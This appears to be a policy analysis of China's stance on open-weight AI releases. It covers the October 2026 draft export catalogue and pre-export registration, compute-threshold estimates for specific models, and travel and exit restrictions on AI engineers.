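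Official approval still matters a great deal to developers because the state could stop open-weight releases. Chinese technology companies remember the crackdown on internet platforms that began in late 2020, and few would publish a flagship model if they expected officials to object. Official praise for open source lowers the risk of such objections and costs the government no money.

### Adoption abroad

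Chinese open-weight models have spread quickly, but nobody can count their users exactly, because a company can download the weights once and serve thousands of people without reporting it.

The best available figures come from Hugging Face. Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 per cent of downloads on the site and American developers for 15.8 per cent, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. By July 2026, Xinhua put the Chinese share over the previous year at 41 per cent, the largest of any country. The share has not necessarily more than doubled, because Xinhua is a state news agency with an interest in a high number and the two calculations may include different things.

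Modified versions are a better sign of serious use, because making them takes work. In September 2025, 63 per cent of new modified models on Hugging Face were based on Chinese models. Qwen alone has more than 100,000 such derivatives, according to Cheung and Wang.

Citing the People's Daily, Xinhua also reports that Chinese open-weight language models have been downloaded more than 10 billion times worldwide. That is more than one download per person on Earth, so many must come from automated systems that fetch the same files repeatedly. The total includes downloads within China.

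Some governments have also chosen Chinese models. Singapore's national AI programme built its latest regional model on Qwen, and Malaysia announced in 2025 that its national AI system would run on DeepSeek. In South Africa, Huawei markets DeepSeek as part of its cloud service. Meinhardt and colleagues caution that a country that uses an open model through a foreign company's cloud may still depend on that company. The country could move the model elsewhere only if it had the hardware and engineers to run it.

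### Webster's case that Beijing has not decided

Webster, who also co-wrote *Beyond DeepSeek*, argued in August 2026 that officials would restrict open releases only if security risks they could not reduce by other means outweighed the economic and diplomatic gains. In his view, Beijing has not yet decided where that threshold lies.

Many foreign observers expect it to be political dissent. Webster considers this unlikely, mainly because the state already watches Chinese platforms so closely. He adds that discontent large enough to overwhelm the state's controls would threaten the Party even if the protesters had no language model.

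He thinks a cyberattack is a more likely trigger. A Chinese model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos could help criminals or hostile states attack critical systems in China. If attackers used it to cause a disaster elsewhere, other countries might blame China, as many did over Covid.

Webster gives two reasons why even a model like that might not change officials' minds. China was already vulnerable to American espionage and sabotage, so a new tool may alter the threat without making it much larger. And a model is dangerous only if someone is able to exploit it. Anthropic found serious flaws using Mythos partly because it had skilled security experts and enormous computing power. An open Chinese model would create a new threat only if some group already had the skill, the computers and the desire to attack China, and lacked just the model.

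Z.ai released GLM-5.3 at the end of August with no public sign that Beijing tried to stop it, which supports his view that the threshold is high.

A demonstration that a model could help create a new pathogen might also alarm China's leaders. They could respond without banning open weights, for example by requiring developers to remove dangerous material from training data or to train models to refuse certain requests. Webster leaves open whether these measures would be enough, but Chinese officials might decide that they were.

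Officials may also believe they have time to respond to new dangers. Silicon Valley's consensus in August was that the leading Chinese open models trailed the best American ones by about six months, and Chinese experts told Webster that the Americans would probably encounter any new danger first. Beijing could then block the next Chinese release or demand specific safeguards.

This plan works only if people discover the danger quickly. Suppose an American model acquires a dangerous ability in January and a Chinese lab publishes the weights of an equally capable model in July. If an accident reveals the ability in April, Beijing has three months to act. If nobody notices until September, the Chinese weights will have been public for two months and officials cannot recall them.

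### Other readings of Beijing's position

Cheung and Wang see Chinese policy as much more deliberate than Webster does. They argue that Beijing supports open weights in response to American chip controls, because developers around the world improve Chinese models at no cost to China. They add that open models help Beijing build goodwill abroad. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor whom they quote, expects countries that adopt these models to accept Chinese technical standards too, and calls this "using technology to carry rules".

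Supporters of open-weight releases also cite security. A government or army that holds a model's weights can run it offline on classified data, and no foreign supplier can cut it off. This is a good reason for Beijing to want Chinese models on Chinese servers, but it does not explain why the weights should be released worldwide, since a private installation would serve the same purpose.

A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models hardly affects national security, because most people cannot run them at a dangerous scale and the United States, which can, already has better ones. The engineer's company benefits from open releases, and the argument weakens as hardware gets cheaper and smaller models improve.

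Cheung and Wang expect Beijing to sort models into tiers, much as legal scholars proposed at the May 2026 roundtable, to keep the benefits of open weights while limiting the risks. They cite the legal scholar Huang Li, who would forbid developers to publish weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. The restriction on finding vulnerabilities would probably cover GLM-5.3. Cheung and Wang show convincingly that open weights serve several Chinese interests, but their evidence of a settled strategy is weaker because much of it comes from scholars and engineers who do not make policy.

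The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that openness and security will become harder to combine as Chinese models approach the frontier. Tiers would not remove the problem, because officials without reliable tests would sometimes misclassify a dangerous model, and its weights would then spread worldwide. This is a serious objection to the tiered approach because China has no established public testing for such dangers.

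Companies may close their models before the government asks them to. In the DigiChina forum, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes that she thinks Xi's speech showed China was not ready to abandon open source. But she expects stricter tests before release, and notes that the rising cost of training makes closed models more tempting. Qwen4-Max is consistent with that commercial pressure, but it appeared a month after the government proposed new export controls, which may also have influenced the decision to keep it closed.

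Arcesati raises the possibility, absent from Webster's list of dangers, that officials who discuss limits on foreign access are worried less about what a model could do than about losing Chinese know-how to competitors. Along with the K3 weights, Moonshot published a technical report and key parts of the infrastructure used to train the model in July. An official worried about losing know-how would have more reason to object to the report and infrastructure than to the weights.

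The evidence since then is mixed. The government chose to use export rules, which fits a concern about technology leaving the country, but open releases would receive an automatic licence under its draft. In October DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad, according to a state-media account cited in ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

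## Export controls on models and registration before overseas release

Until October 2026, no software entry in China's export catalogue named large language models. A draft revision from the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology would require a licence to export the strongest models but still let foreigners use them online. The draft is not yet law, but a requirement to register certain transfers abroad took effect on the day the ministries published it.

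### The export catalogue before 2026

China has two parallel export control systems. Trivium China (2026) describes the better-known one, under the Export Control Law of 2020, as the mechanism Beijing has used to restrict critical minerals during trade disputes with Washington. The other dates from 2001 and covers civilian technology, including industrial know-how and licences. Its main document is the export catalogue.

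Exporting technology that the catalogue lists as restricted requires a licence. Technology outside the catalogue can be exported without one, but the exporter must register the contract, as a MOFCOM spokesperson explains in Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*.

*Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), CSET's English translation of the July 2025 catalogue, has 23 prohibited entries and 109 restricted ones, ranging from silkworm breeding to laser sensors. AI appears mainly in an entry on information processing, which restricts speech synthesis, speech recognition and AI interfaces for Chinese and minority languages, automatic exam marking, and the technology behind personalised recommendations.

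One line in that entry could arguably cover language models anyway. It restricts Chinese-to-foreign-language translation technology that scores above 4.5 out of 5 on a machine-translation scale, and a good chatbot might well score that high. But Chinese developers have uploaded many such models with no public sign that officials ever applied this line to them.

The catalogue's numerical limits can become outdated. For example, the catalogue still restricts software for supercomputers that perform 97 trillion operations per second, a speed that a single modern AI chip exceeds in the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses.

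Drafts of the catalogue can also take a year to become final. An earlier version restricted AI interface technology in general, and a December 2022 draft narrowed the restriction to interfaces for Chinese and minority languages, according to Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*. The narrower wording became official in December 2023.

### The talks of mid-2026 and the tiered proposal

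In meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in June and early July 2026, MOFCOM discussed limits on foreign access to models, including ones the companies had not yet released. Two sources told Reuters that the limits might apply only to future models, according to The Straits Times. Reuters could not find out how such limits would work.

Later in July, the Financial Times cited two people involved in the discussions who described possible limits on foreign downloads of model weights and on sending key training data abroad, according to the summary in OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. Foreign customers would still have been able to use the models as a service. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) reports that MOFCOM was also consulting semiconductor companies.

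MOFCOM's spokesperson confirmed on 16 October that the ministries had consulted the main companies before publishing the draft. 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) reprints the statement. Work on the draft began in the first half of the year, according to *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a post by 玉渊谭天, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV.

Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, two Dacheng lawyers who took part in the discussions, told the account that some of the AI entries had changed since the first version to keep up with the industry, and that the published text reflected many of the companies' concerns. The more alarming details, such as using the national security law against technology leaks, still come from anonymous sources.

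As the July reports said, the draft does not restrict online services. It is much milder on downloads than the reports suggested, because a developer publishing weights would get an automatic licence, a simplified export licence meant to be granted as soon as the exporter applies. The companies may have talked the ministry out of a stricter rule, or the reports' sources may have described an option that officials never favoured.

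The draft is also milder than the tiered scheme legal scholars proposed at their May 2026 roundtable. That scheme would have barred the most sensitive frontier models from public release or kept them within China. The Reuters story treated it as a hint of what officials might do.

The October draft also has tiers, but it sorts general-purpose models mostly by training data, size and ranking, without assessing how dangerous each one is. A lab with one of the world's best models could generally still publish the weights, and the ministries have announced no safety review required before release.

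### Announcement 48: a draft and a duty

MOFCOM's Announcement 48 (商务部, 2026) contains two measures with very different legal force.

The first, the draft catalogue, would add 40 technologies, of which 23 are in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. Companies could not export 14 of the 40 and would need a licence to export the other 26. The public could comment on the draft from 16 October to 15 November.

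Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) reports that no final version had appeared on the ministry's pages by 28 October, when the consultation still had more than two weeks to run. If this revision takes as long as the one that began in December 2022, the final catalogue will arrive in late 2027.

The second measure, pre-export registration, has applied since 16 October and will last until the revised catalogue takes effect. Before exporting any technology listed in the draft catalogue, a company must register the transfer in MOFCOM's online system. It must name itself and the recipient, and give the destination, the technology, its purpose and the expected value. Companies must also register transfers that had begun by 16 October but were not complete.

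A company must register if it transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses domestic technology for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. MOFCOM can also require registration in other cases by issuing a notice.

Exporters judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. The announcement doesn't provide for testing the model, and it sets no waiting period or grounds for refusal. It also sets no penalty for failing to register, though other trade laws may impose one. As written, registration is therefore much less demanding than the generative AI filing, in which officials at two levels test a model before its public launch in China.

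The required details suit a sale better than an open release. A lab that uploads weights to Hugging Face has no single recipient or destination and usually charges nothing. Of the four triggers, licensing technology for use abroad fits an open release most closely, because even a very permissive licence gives foreigners permission to use the model. The announcement does not specify what such a lab should enter as the recipient.

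### What the draft would control

The annex to the announcement contains the technical criteria. Token Runner gives the main ones with their catalogue codes, and 荣 (2026) adds more of the figures for agents in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the magazine 南风窗.

| Technology | Criterion | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service | Ban |
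| Large models | Trained on "important data" and then offered as a service; or at least 10^26 training operations; or at least 2 trillion parameters; or capability in the global top ten | Licence |
| Agents | High performance in planning, teamwork, tool use or rapid decisions | Licence |
| Agents | The same performance, built specially or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Ban |
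| Computing clusters | Technology for clusters of more than 10,000 accelerator chips | Licence |
| Cyber tools | AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | Ban |
| Cyber tools | AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities | Licence |

A model needs to meet only one of the four criteria in the second row. 玉渊谭天 points out that size does not matter for the data criteria. A small model trained on sensitive records could need a licence, while a much larger chatbot trained without such data might not.

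Both data categories come from older Chinese law. The Data Security Law of 2021 defines core data as data that bears on national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests. Important data is broader and less sensitive. A regulation in force since January 2025 defines it as data from particular fields, groups or regions, or of a certain precision or scale, that could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if leaked, altered or misused. Ministries and regions draw up the detailed lists.

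Detailed operating records of a regional power grid might count as important data. Ordinary web pages are unlikely to be core data, so the ban would probably not affect commercial chatbots and would apply mainly to models built with state records. A developer that trains on data from a ministry or state company would have to find out how officials classify that data.

An agent meets the performance criterion if it can break a task into a chain of at least 20 steps with 80 per cent accuracy and complete the steps with 90 per cent success. It also qualifies if it can coordinate at least 60 agents at once, within limits on delay and inconsistency, or if it can handle at least 200 outside tools and choose the right one 90 per cent of the time.

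An agent can have a high success rate on individual steps and still fail most long tasks. If each of 20 steps succeeds 90 per cent of the time and failures are independent, the agent completes the whole task about 12 per cent of the time (0.9^20). An agent that fails at about seven of eight long tasks could therefore still need an export licence. Rong (荣) thinks the controls might affect the work agents of Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai if the companies transfer them abroad or install them there.

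Separate conditions apply to systems that make rapid decisions. To meet them, a system must, among other things, respond within 200 milliseconds while controlling at least ten units, and beat more than 90 per cent of humans in standard games. 荣 notes that game-playing AI from Tencent and NetEase already plays far above that level. The companies could still export the games, but might need a licence for the decision engines behind them.

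For clusters, the controls cover methods for making thousands of chips work together, such as high-speed connections and ways to continue training when a chip fails. In 荣's reading, a Chinese company would need a licence to sell a Gulf state a complete plan for a 10,000-chip computing centre. If the company built and ran the centre itself, an automatic licence could apply, according to the ministry's statement.

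### The treatment of each channel

The ministry's basic test is whether restricted technology leaves China, so the form of a release matters a great deal.

| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, website, app or online software | Outside the controls on model exports |
| "Lightweight" version on the user's own device | Outside the controls on model exports |
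| Installation on the developer's own cloud abroad | Covered, but an automatic licence can apply |
| Installation on a foreign customer's servers | Covered, normally with a licence |
| First open release of the weights | Covered, with an automatic licence |
| Further copying of public weights | Outside the controls |

A German company could keep using a Chinese model through an API even if the model ranked first in the world. But the developer would need a licence to install a closed model of that rank in the company's data centre.

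API access alone is not an export, but a developer that wants to answer German requests from a data centre in Frankfurt must first export the weights to Frankfurt. The ministry says an automatic licence can apply when a company uses its own cloud abroad, because the risk there is relatively easy to control.

The exclusion for lightweight versions fits the basic test less well, since at least some weights end up on a device abroad. The spokesperson may have meant small models for phones, but did not explain how small a lightweight version has to be, so it is unclear whether the term covers a model that needs a powerful desktop computer.

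The spokesperson also mentioned only restricted models when excluding APIs and apps. A model trained on core data would be in the prohibited group, so it is unclear whether a company could offer foreigners online access to it.

### First publication and later copying

The draft does not cover technology that has already entered the public domain through open source or academic papers. Newspapers reported this exemption alongside the automatic licence for open releases. The exemption helps people who copy a model that is already public, while the licence is for the developer that makes it public.

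If a lab in Hangzhou finishes a model with 2.5 trillion parameters and uploads the weights, the exemption for public technology does not cover that upload, because the weights are not yet public. The upload sends restricted technology abroad for the first time, so the lab would need its automatic licence beforehand. Once the weights are public, a cloud company in Singapore can copy them without Chinese approval.

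The lab also cannot rely on the exemption for its next model. If it improves the weights in private and installs the new version for a Singaporean bank, the exemption still covers the old version but not the improvements, which have never been public.

These rules favor older models such as Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published in July 2026, well before the announcement. Moonshot released the K3.1 Pro weights in early November, when the interim registration duty already applied. If K3.1 Pro is as large as the model it came from, Moonshot should have registered it before uploading the weights. The CCTV-linked post of 22 October names only DeepSeek and MiniMax, but it predates the K3.1 Pro release and so doesn't show whether Moonshot registered.

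The exemption may also depend on what counts as open source. K3's licence restricts some commercial use, and Moonshot calls the model "open weight". 荣 assumes that K3 and the open version of Qwen3.8-Max are exempt, which is the sensible reading because the files are already available worldwide. Published academic papers are exempt, but the spokesperson did not list a paper's first publication among the cases for an automatic licence. A researcher with a new method for running very large clusters might want to check whether a licence is needed before submitting it to a foreign journal.

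### The criteria applied to DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3

DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to 荣, so it is below the limit of 2 trillion. Kimi K3 is above it. To check the limit of 10^26 training operations, an outsider has to estimate the computing work from the size of the model and its training data:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The model performs about two operations per parameter to process a token and about four more to learn from it. Only active parameters count, because large models of this kind use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token.

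DeepSeek published the training figures for V3, which it released in December 2024. The model has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training therefore took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly 3 per cent of the limit.

If V4 Pro uses the same share of its parameters, 5.5 per cent, and trained on about twice as many tokens, it has 88 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens. That gives an estimate of 1.6 × 10^25 operations. If K3 has 3 trillion parameters in total, the top of the range for the largest Chinese models, the same share gives 165 billion active parameters and an estimate of 3.0 × 10^25 operations.

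| Criterion | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 2 trillion parameters | No (1.6 trillion) | Yes |
| At least 10^26 operations | Probably not (about 1.6 × 10^25) | Probably not (about 3.0 × 10^25) |
| Global top ten | Yes, according to 荣 | Not needed, since its size is enough |
| Result for new, unpublished weights | Licence, because of the ranking alone | Licence, because of size |
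| Result for the public weights | Exempt | Exempt |

These estimates depend on assumed figures, but only a large error in them would change the result. At the size assumed here, K3 would need about 100 trillion training tokens to reach the limit. The formula leaves out some of the later training, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks. Even if that doubled the total, both models would remain below 10^26. The draft does not appear to explain whether such training counts, or whether K3.1 Pro's total includes the operations Moonshot used for K3.

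The computing limit therefore probably covers few Chinese models at present, as one would expect in an industry short of chips. The number of parameters and the ranking will matter much more. A developer could also stay below the limit of 2 trillion parameters by building a somewhat smaller model, which, judging by V4 Pro, could still rank near the top.

Because Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 has more than 2 trillion parameters and closed weights, Baidu would need a licence under the draft to install it on a foreign customer's servers. Baidu could sell access to the model abroad through an API without a licence.

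### Who decides what is in the top ten

A note in the annex defines world-leading capability as ranking in the global top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export. It evidently does not name the evaluations or specify who decides when their rankings differ. For example, a model might rank ninth on coding tests and fourteenth by users' votes.

It is also unclear whether the ten places are for models or companies. Leading developers often release several versions of a model at once. If each version counts separately, three or four American companies could fill most of the list, which would exclude many Chinese flagship models. If each company gets only one place, the list would probably include several more Chinese developers.

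Rankings also change within weeks. A model ranked twelfth in the world when a developer signs a contract to install it could be eighth by the day of delivery. Models are more likely to fall in the rankings as new ones appear, so a developer could avoid the licence by waiting. Before an open release, a model may have no public ranking because nobody outside the company has tested it.

Whether the draft covers V4 Pro depends entirely on this criterion. 荣 puts it in the top ten without naming the ranking. V4 Pro came out in April, before K3, GLM-5.3 and several newer American models. Token Runner declines to say which companies' models the draft would cover, because the ministry has named none.

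The cyber entries could matter even more. The July 2025 catalogue already restricts technology for discovering vulnerabilities and writing malicious code. The draft would restrict AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities and ban exports of AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malicious code. The spokesperson's reason was that hostile groups could use such technology against critical infrastructure.

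Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is a general-purpose model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. An open release could still get an automatic licence if officials regarded the model only as a tool for discovering vulnerabilities. If they classified a model like it as technology for generating malicious code, no licence would be available, and Z.ai could not publish the weights. The malicious-code entry was probably meant for specialised hacking systems, but nearly every strong coding model can write some malicious code, so the ministries would need to distinguish clearly between specialised hacking systems and general coding models.

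### The registrations by DeepSeek and MiniMax

The first registrations became public within a week. 玉渊谭天 reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had smoothly completed registration, and had openly released models and licensed models for use abroad. It did not name the models.

English-language reports made this sound more like permission. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, translated the post as saying that the companies had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) refers to an approval, though it adds that people abroad could already use DeepSeek's models. The post's Chinese text mentions only formalities that the companies had completed. This matches the announcement, which describes no approval to obtain.

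The evidence is stronger for MiniMax than for DeepSeek, where the main evidence is the state-linked post. According to Token Runner, MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had registered the open release and overseas licensing of some of its models under Announcement 48. Stan notes that neither company immediately replied to Reuters.

Both registrations took at most six days from the announcement. DeepSeek's open-weight model V4.1-Flash-1017 is dated 17 October, the day after the registration duty began. If DeepSeek registered this model, and did so before uploading it as the rules require, registration took about a day. But the model may have been below all the thresholds and needed no registration.

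### A limited rule or a possible veto

Chinese officials describe the revision as routine. The spokesperson said that the ministries had adjusted the catalogue several times since 2001, that this revision was not aimed at any country, and that most AI technology would remain free to export. The ministries also promised to remove technologies that are no longer advanced, which matters because fixed limits like 2 trillion parameters could become as outdated as the supercomputer limit.

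State media have defended the draft in similar terms. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the trade scholar Cui Fan argues that regular updates help stop other countries from "cherry-picking" advanced Chinese technology while they restrict China's own research. 玉渊谭天 points out that the ministry wrote more about what it would not control than about what it would. It also argues that numerical limits save companies from guessing what regulators want.

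DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) describes the proposed restrictions as more clearly defined. The ministries left out a limit on foreign downloads that they had reportedly discussed in July. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that the API exclusion could allow DeepSeek and Alibaba to keep expanding abroad while Beijing gains more oversight of sensitive transfers.

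That oversight worries people who depend on Chinese models. Once developers have to report each major release in advance, officials have time to object. The announcement doesn't let officials refuse a registration, but a developer that needs state funding and computing power might well delay a release after a phone call from an official. MOFCOM can also extend the registration requirement to new cases by issuing a notice.

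The automatic licence leaves more room for refusal than registration does, because officials could later decide that certain models no longer qualify for it. The spokesperson said only that exporters would "basically" be able to export as soon as they reported. The criteria also apply specifically to the most capable models, which a worried government would most want to stop.

Export registration could become a licence in practice, as China's generative AI filing already has. However, the CAC built an elaborate system of documents and tests around that filing, and MOFCOM has announced nothing similar for exports. Unless MOFCOM examines models, it will have little basis for rejecting them on safety grounds.

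Officials could informally block an open release even before October, as Webster noted in August. Registration gives them earlier and more systematic information, which makes that power easier to use. The only two registrations on public record went through quickly, and no developer is known to have had one refused or delayed. On this evidence, registration is not currently a veto, though it could become one without much new legislation.

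The final catalogue could reduce the uncertainty by setting a deadline for automatic licences and a short list of grounds for refusing them. Liu Hongmei expects that companies with restricted technology can apply for licences without disrupting their overseas plans. But according to 玉渊谭天, the companies now mainly want to know whether clearer instructions on the procedure will follow.

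## Travel restrictions on engineers, founders and their families

A developer's engineers remember much of what it has learned about training, such as which experiments failed, and they can take that knowledge abroad without sending a file. A rival cannot learn how to build the next model just by downloading the current model's weights. According to press reports, in 2025 Chinese officials began advising leading AI staff to avoid the United States, and by 2026 some staff needed permission for any foreign trip. Separately, a regulation in force since 15 September 2026 lets ministries stop people who have broken technology export rules from leaving China.

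### Advice, passport custody, approval and exit bans

News stories sometimes call all of these travel bans, but they have very different consequences for the traveller.

| Practice | Who imposes it | Effect on the traveller | Evidence for AI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Officials | Can go, at the risk of displeasing them | A 2025 press report |
| Passport custody | The employer | Has to ask for the passport back | Press reports with few details |
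| Travel approval | Government agencies | Needs permission before a trip | Two Bloomberg reports from 2026, with anonymous sources |
| Exit ban | A ministry, court or other authority | Border officers refuse exit | Published law, and press reports about the founders of Manus |

Exit bans and employers' travel rules differ in legal force. Song and Guan (2026), two lawyers who analysed the new regulation, explain that an employee who travels without the employer's approval has generally broken only an internal rule. Border officers can enforce an exit ban only after a competent authority has formally imposed it and notified them. An employer's permission to travel does not exempt anyone from a ban.

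Song and Guan wrote about public officials, but their reasoning should also apply to a private company. It does not settle what happens to an engineer who ignores a government agency's demand to get approval before travelling. The practices can also reinforce each other, because someone whose employer holds their passport cannot leave even if no authority has banned them.

### What the press has reported since 2025

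The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised top AI founders and researchers not to visit the United States, but had not forbidden it. ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026), a republished Bloomberg story, mentions this advice as background and adds that some engineers at private companies had needed for some time to report their foreign travel plans, though not necessarily to get permission.

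Reports from early 2025 said that DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports. Noqta's *China Limits Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at DeepSeek, Alibaba* (2026) mentions staff reportedly surrendering passports, but not how many or to whom. State-owned companies in China are known to hold their senior executives' passports, but the practice would be unusual at a private start-up.

On 26 May 2026 Bloomberg reported that government agencies had begun requiring people who do advanced AI work at private companies to get approval for foreign trips. *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) attributes this to people familiar with the matter and names Alibaba and DeepSeek as examples. Reuters could not immediately verify the story (Ghosh, 2026, *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*).

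Bloomberg reported on 28 September that the requirement now extended to some relatives. Spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives need Beijing's approval even for short trips abroad, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Internetua's Ukrainian summary of the same report, *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), adds that two of the sources said agencies had already told several specialists to get their families' trips approved.

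The many other outlets that carried these stories were relaying Bloomberg, so their coverage is not independent confirmation. Still, Bloomberg spoke to several people, and its second report is consistent with its first. The approval requirement is probably real, but its exact scope is much less certain.

### Who needs approval and how a request is handled

Some founders, researchers and executives have been told that they need approval to travel. According to ThePrint, officials choose them by their importance to the country rather than only by seniority or employer. A young researcher who knows how to train a frontier model could therefore need permission even if a more senior manager at the same company does not. Bloomberg gave Alibaba and DeepSeek only as examples, so staff at Moonshot or Z.ai may also need approval.

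The September report mentions prominent start-up founders and the heads of strategically important companies in AI-related fields. Bloomberg's sources expected officials to add more people to the list over time, but did not know whether the family rule applied to everyone on it. Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令* (2026) repeats the caveat about the family rule.

An agency tells someone that they are on the list, and that person must then get permission from the "relevant authorities" before travelling. No public document appears to name the agency that decides, the form to fill in, the deadline for an answer or the grounds for refusal. There is also no public record of how many requests succeed. If officials approve nearly all of them within days, the government mainly uses the system to track where its best engineers are going. The system is in effect a ban on travel to the United States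 if officials routinely refuse trips there.

The number of people affected is also not publicly known. Neither the government nor the companies publish the list, and the people on it have good reason not to discuss it with journalists. The industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to Bloomberg's requests for comment in May.

### The exit rules of September 2026

The law on exit bans is much easier to examine. Premier Li Qiang signed the new regulation, which officials announced on 31 July, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026). Most of its 19 articles cover matters unrelated to technology, such as safety warnings for tourists and the supervision of visa agents.

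Article 4 of the State Council's *国务院关于出境入境管理的规定* (2026) allows exit bans on Chinese citizens for three reasons.

| Reason | Who decides | Length of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
| Illegal activity abroad that endangers national security and interests | A national ministry or, after verification by a diplomatic mission or similar body, the person's provincial government | Six months to three years after the person's return |
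| Breaking rules on export control, technology trade or similar matters in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | MOFCOM or another national ministry | Not specified |

Some coverage does not distinguish between the second and third reasons. The three-year limit that Mok (2026) describes in *State Council, Regulations for the Control of Entry and Exit* applies to illegal activity abroad, not to an engineer banned for a technology violation. The ministry could set a short term for such a ban, but the article does not require it to set any term.

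As worded, Article 4 requires both a violation and a possible danger to industrial or technological security for a technology ban. Song and Guan conclude that a person's occupation or employer is not enough. CISTEC (2026), a Japanese trade-control organisation, reads the article more broadly, as a clear legal basis for banning people who may threaten national security even if they have not broken a specific rule such as an export control. The wording supports Song and Guan, but the practical difference may be small. The Exit and Entry Administration Law, in force since 2013, already lets ministries stop citizens from leaving if they may endanger national security and interests, even without a violation.

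Article 4 also does not require a court or regulator to establish the violation first. MOFCOM, which writes many of the technology export rules, can apparently decide for itself that someone has broken them and then ban that person from leaving the country.

The new power could help enforce pre-export registration, which has no penalty of its own. If a lab didn't register a model that met one of the draft catalogue's criteria before uploading it, MOFCOM could argue that the manager responsible had broken a technology export rule. It could then impose an exit ban on the manager if it also saw a possible danger to technological security. This is an inference from the two texts, and no such case seems to be public.

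Companies also have to consider what their staff say abroad. Song and Guan ask whether oral communication, remote access, cloud storage or a portable device could count as transferring controlled technology. They advise companies to check core technical staff's trips in advance, keep written records and set clear limits on what travellers may discuss. Companies that follow this advice will run their own approval systems, even if no official has asked them to.

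The regulation also covers Chinese citizens who work for foreign companies. According to the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026), Kyodo reported that this worried businesses and that it was unclear how officials would enforce the rules. Article 4 does not cover a founder who has become a citizen of another country, because China does not recognise dual nationality. But CISTEC notes that the 2013 law lets officials stop foreigners from leaving if they are criminal suspects or if another law or regulation bars their exit.

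### Notice, appeal and questions at the border

Article 6 requires the authority that imposes a ban to tell the person in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis for it, and how to challenge it ("avenues of redress" in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration*, 2026). The regulation does not create a special appeal body. Under general Chinese administrative law, the person would normally ask for the decision to be reconsidered or go to court. A request to reconsider a ministry's decision goes back to the same ministry.

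The authority does not have to tell the person anything if doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation. That exception could easily cover most technology cases, since officials justify these bans on security grounds. People under exit bans often learn of them only when they try to travel, according to *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), a Globe and Mail story. Someone given no notice or reasons would have little basis for an appeal.

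Border officers can also stop a traveller without an Article 4 decision. Article 3 lets them ask about the purpose of a trip and demand documents and electronic data, and they can refuse exit to anyone who lies. An engineer who describes a job interview in California as a holiday could therefore be stopped from leaving.

None of this explains the travel approvals that Bloomberg reported. Song and Guan find no new general approval system in the regulation, and its technology clause covers people who have broken a rule, not their spouses or children. The Business Times also treats the regulation as separate from the approvals. The approvals may rest on unpublished instructions, other security rules or just a company's reluctance to defy officials, so an engineer who wanted to contest a refusal would first have to find out its basis.

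Chinese officials and state media present the regulation as routine. An official question-and-answer text carried by Zhitongcaijing (2026, machine-translated) describes the exit bans as an improvement made under powers in the existing law. In an August editorial, the Global Times accused foreign media of exaggerating and called the changes a refinement of existing rules. The 2013 law supports part of this argument. But the regulation names technology exports as a reason for a ban and MOFCOM as an authority that can impose one, which makes the power easier to use and lets engineers know that it may apply to them.

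Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP that the security grounds were vague and easy to adjust, and that outsiders would learn how officials apply them only from actual cases (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). In the same article, Dylan Loh of Nanyang Technological University said the rules signalled that China would act against leaks in sensitive areas. That signal could change behaviour even if MOFCOM never bans an engineer from travelling.

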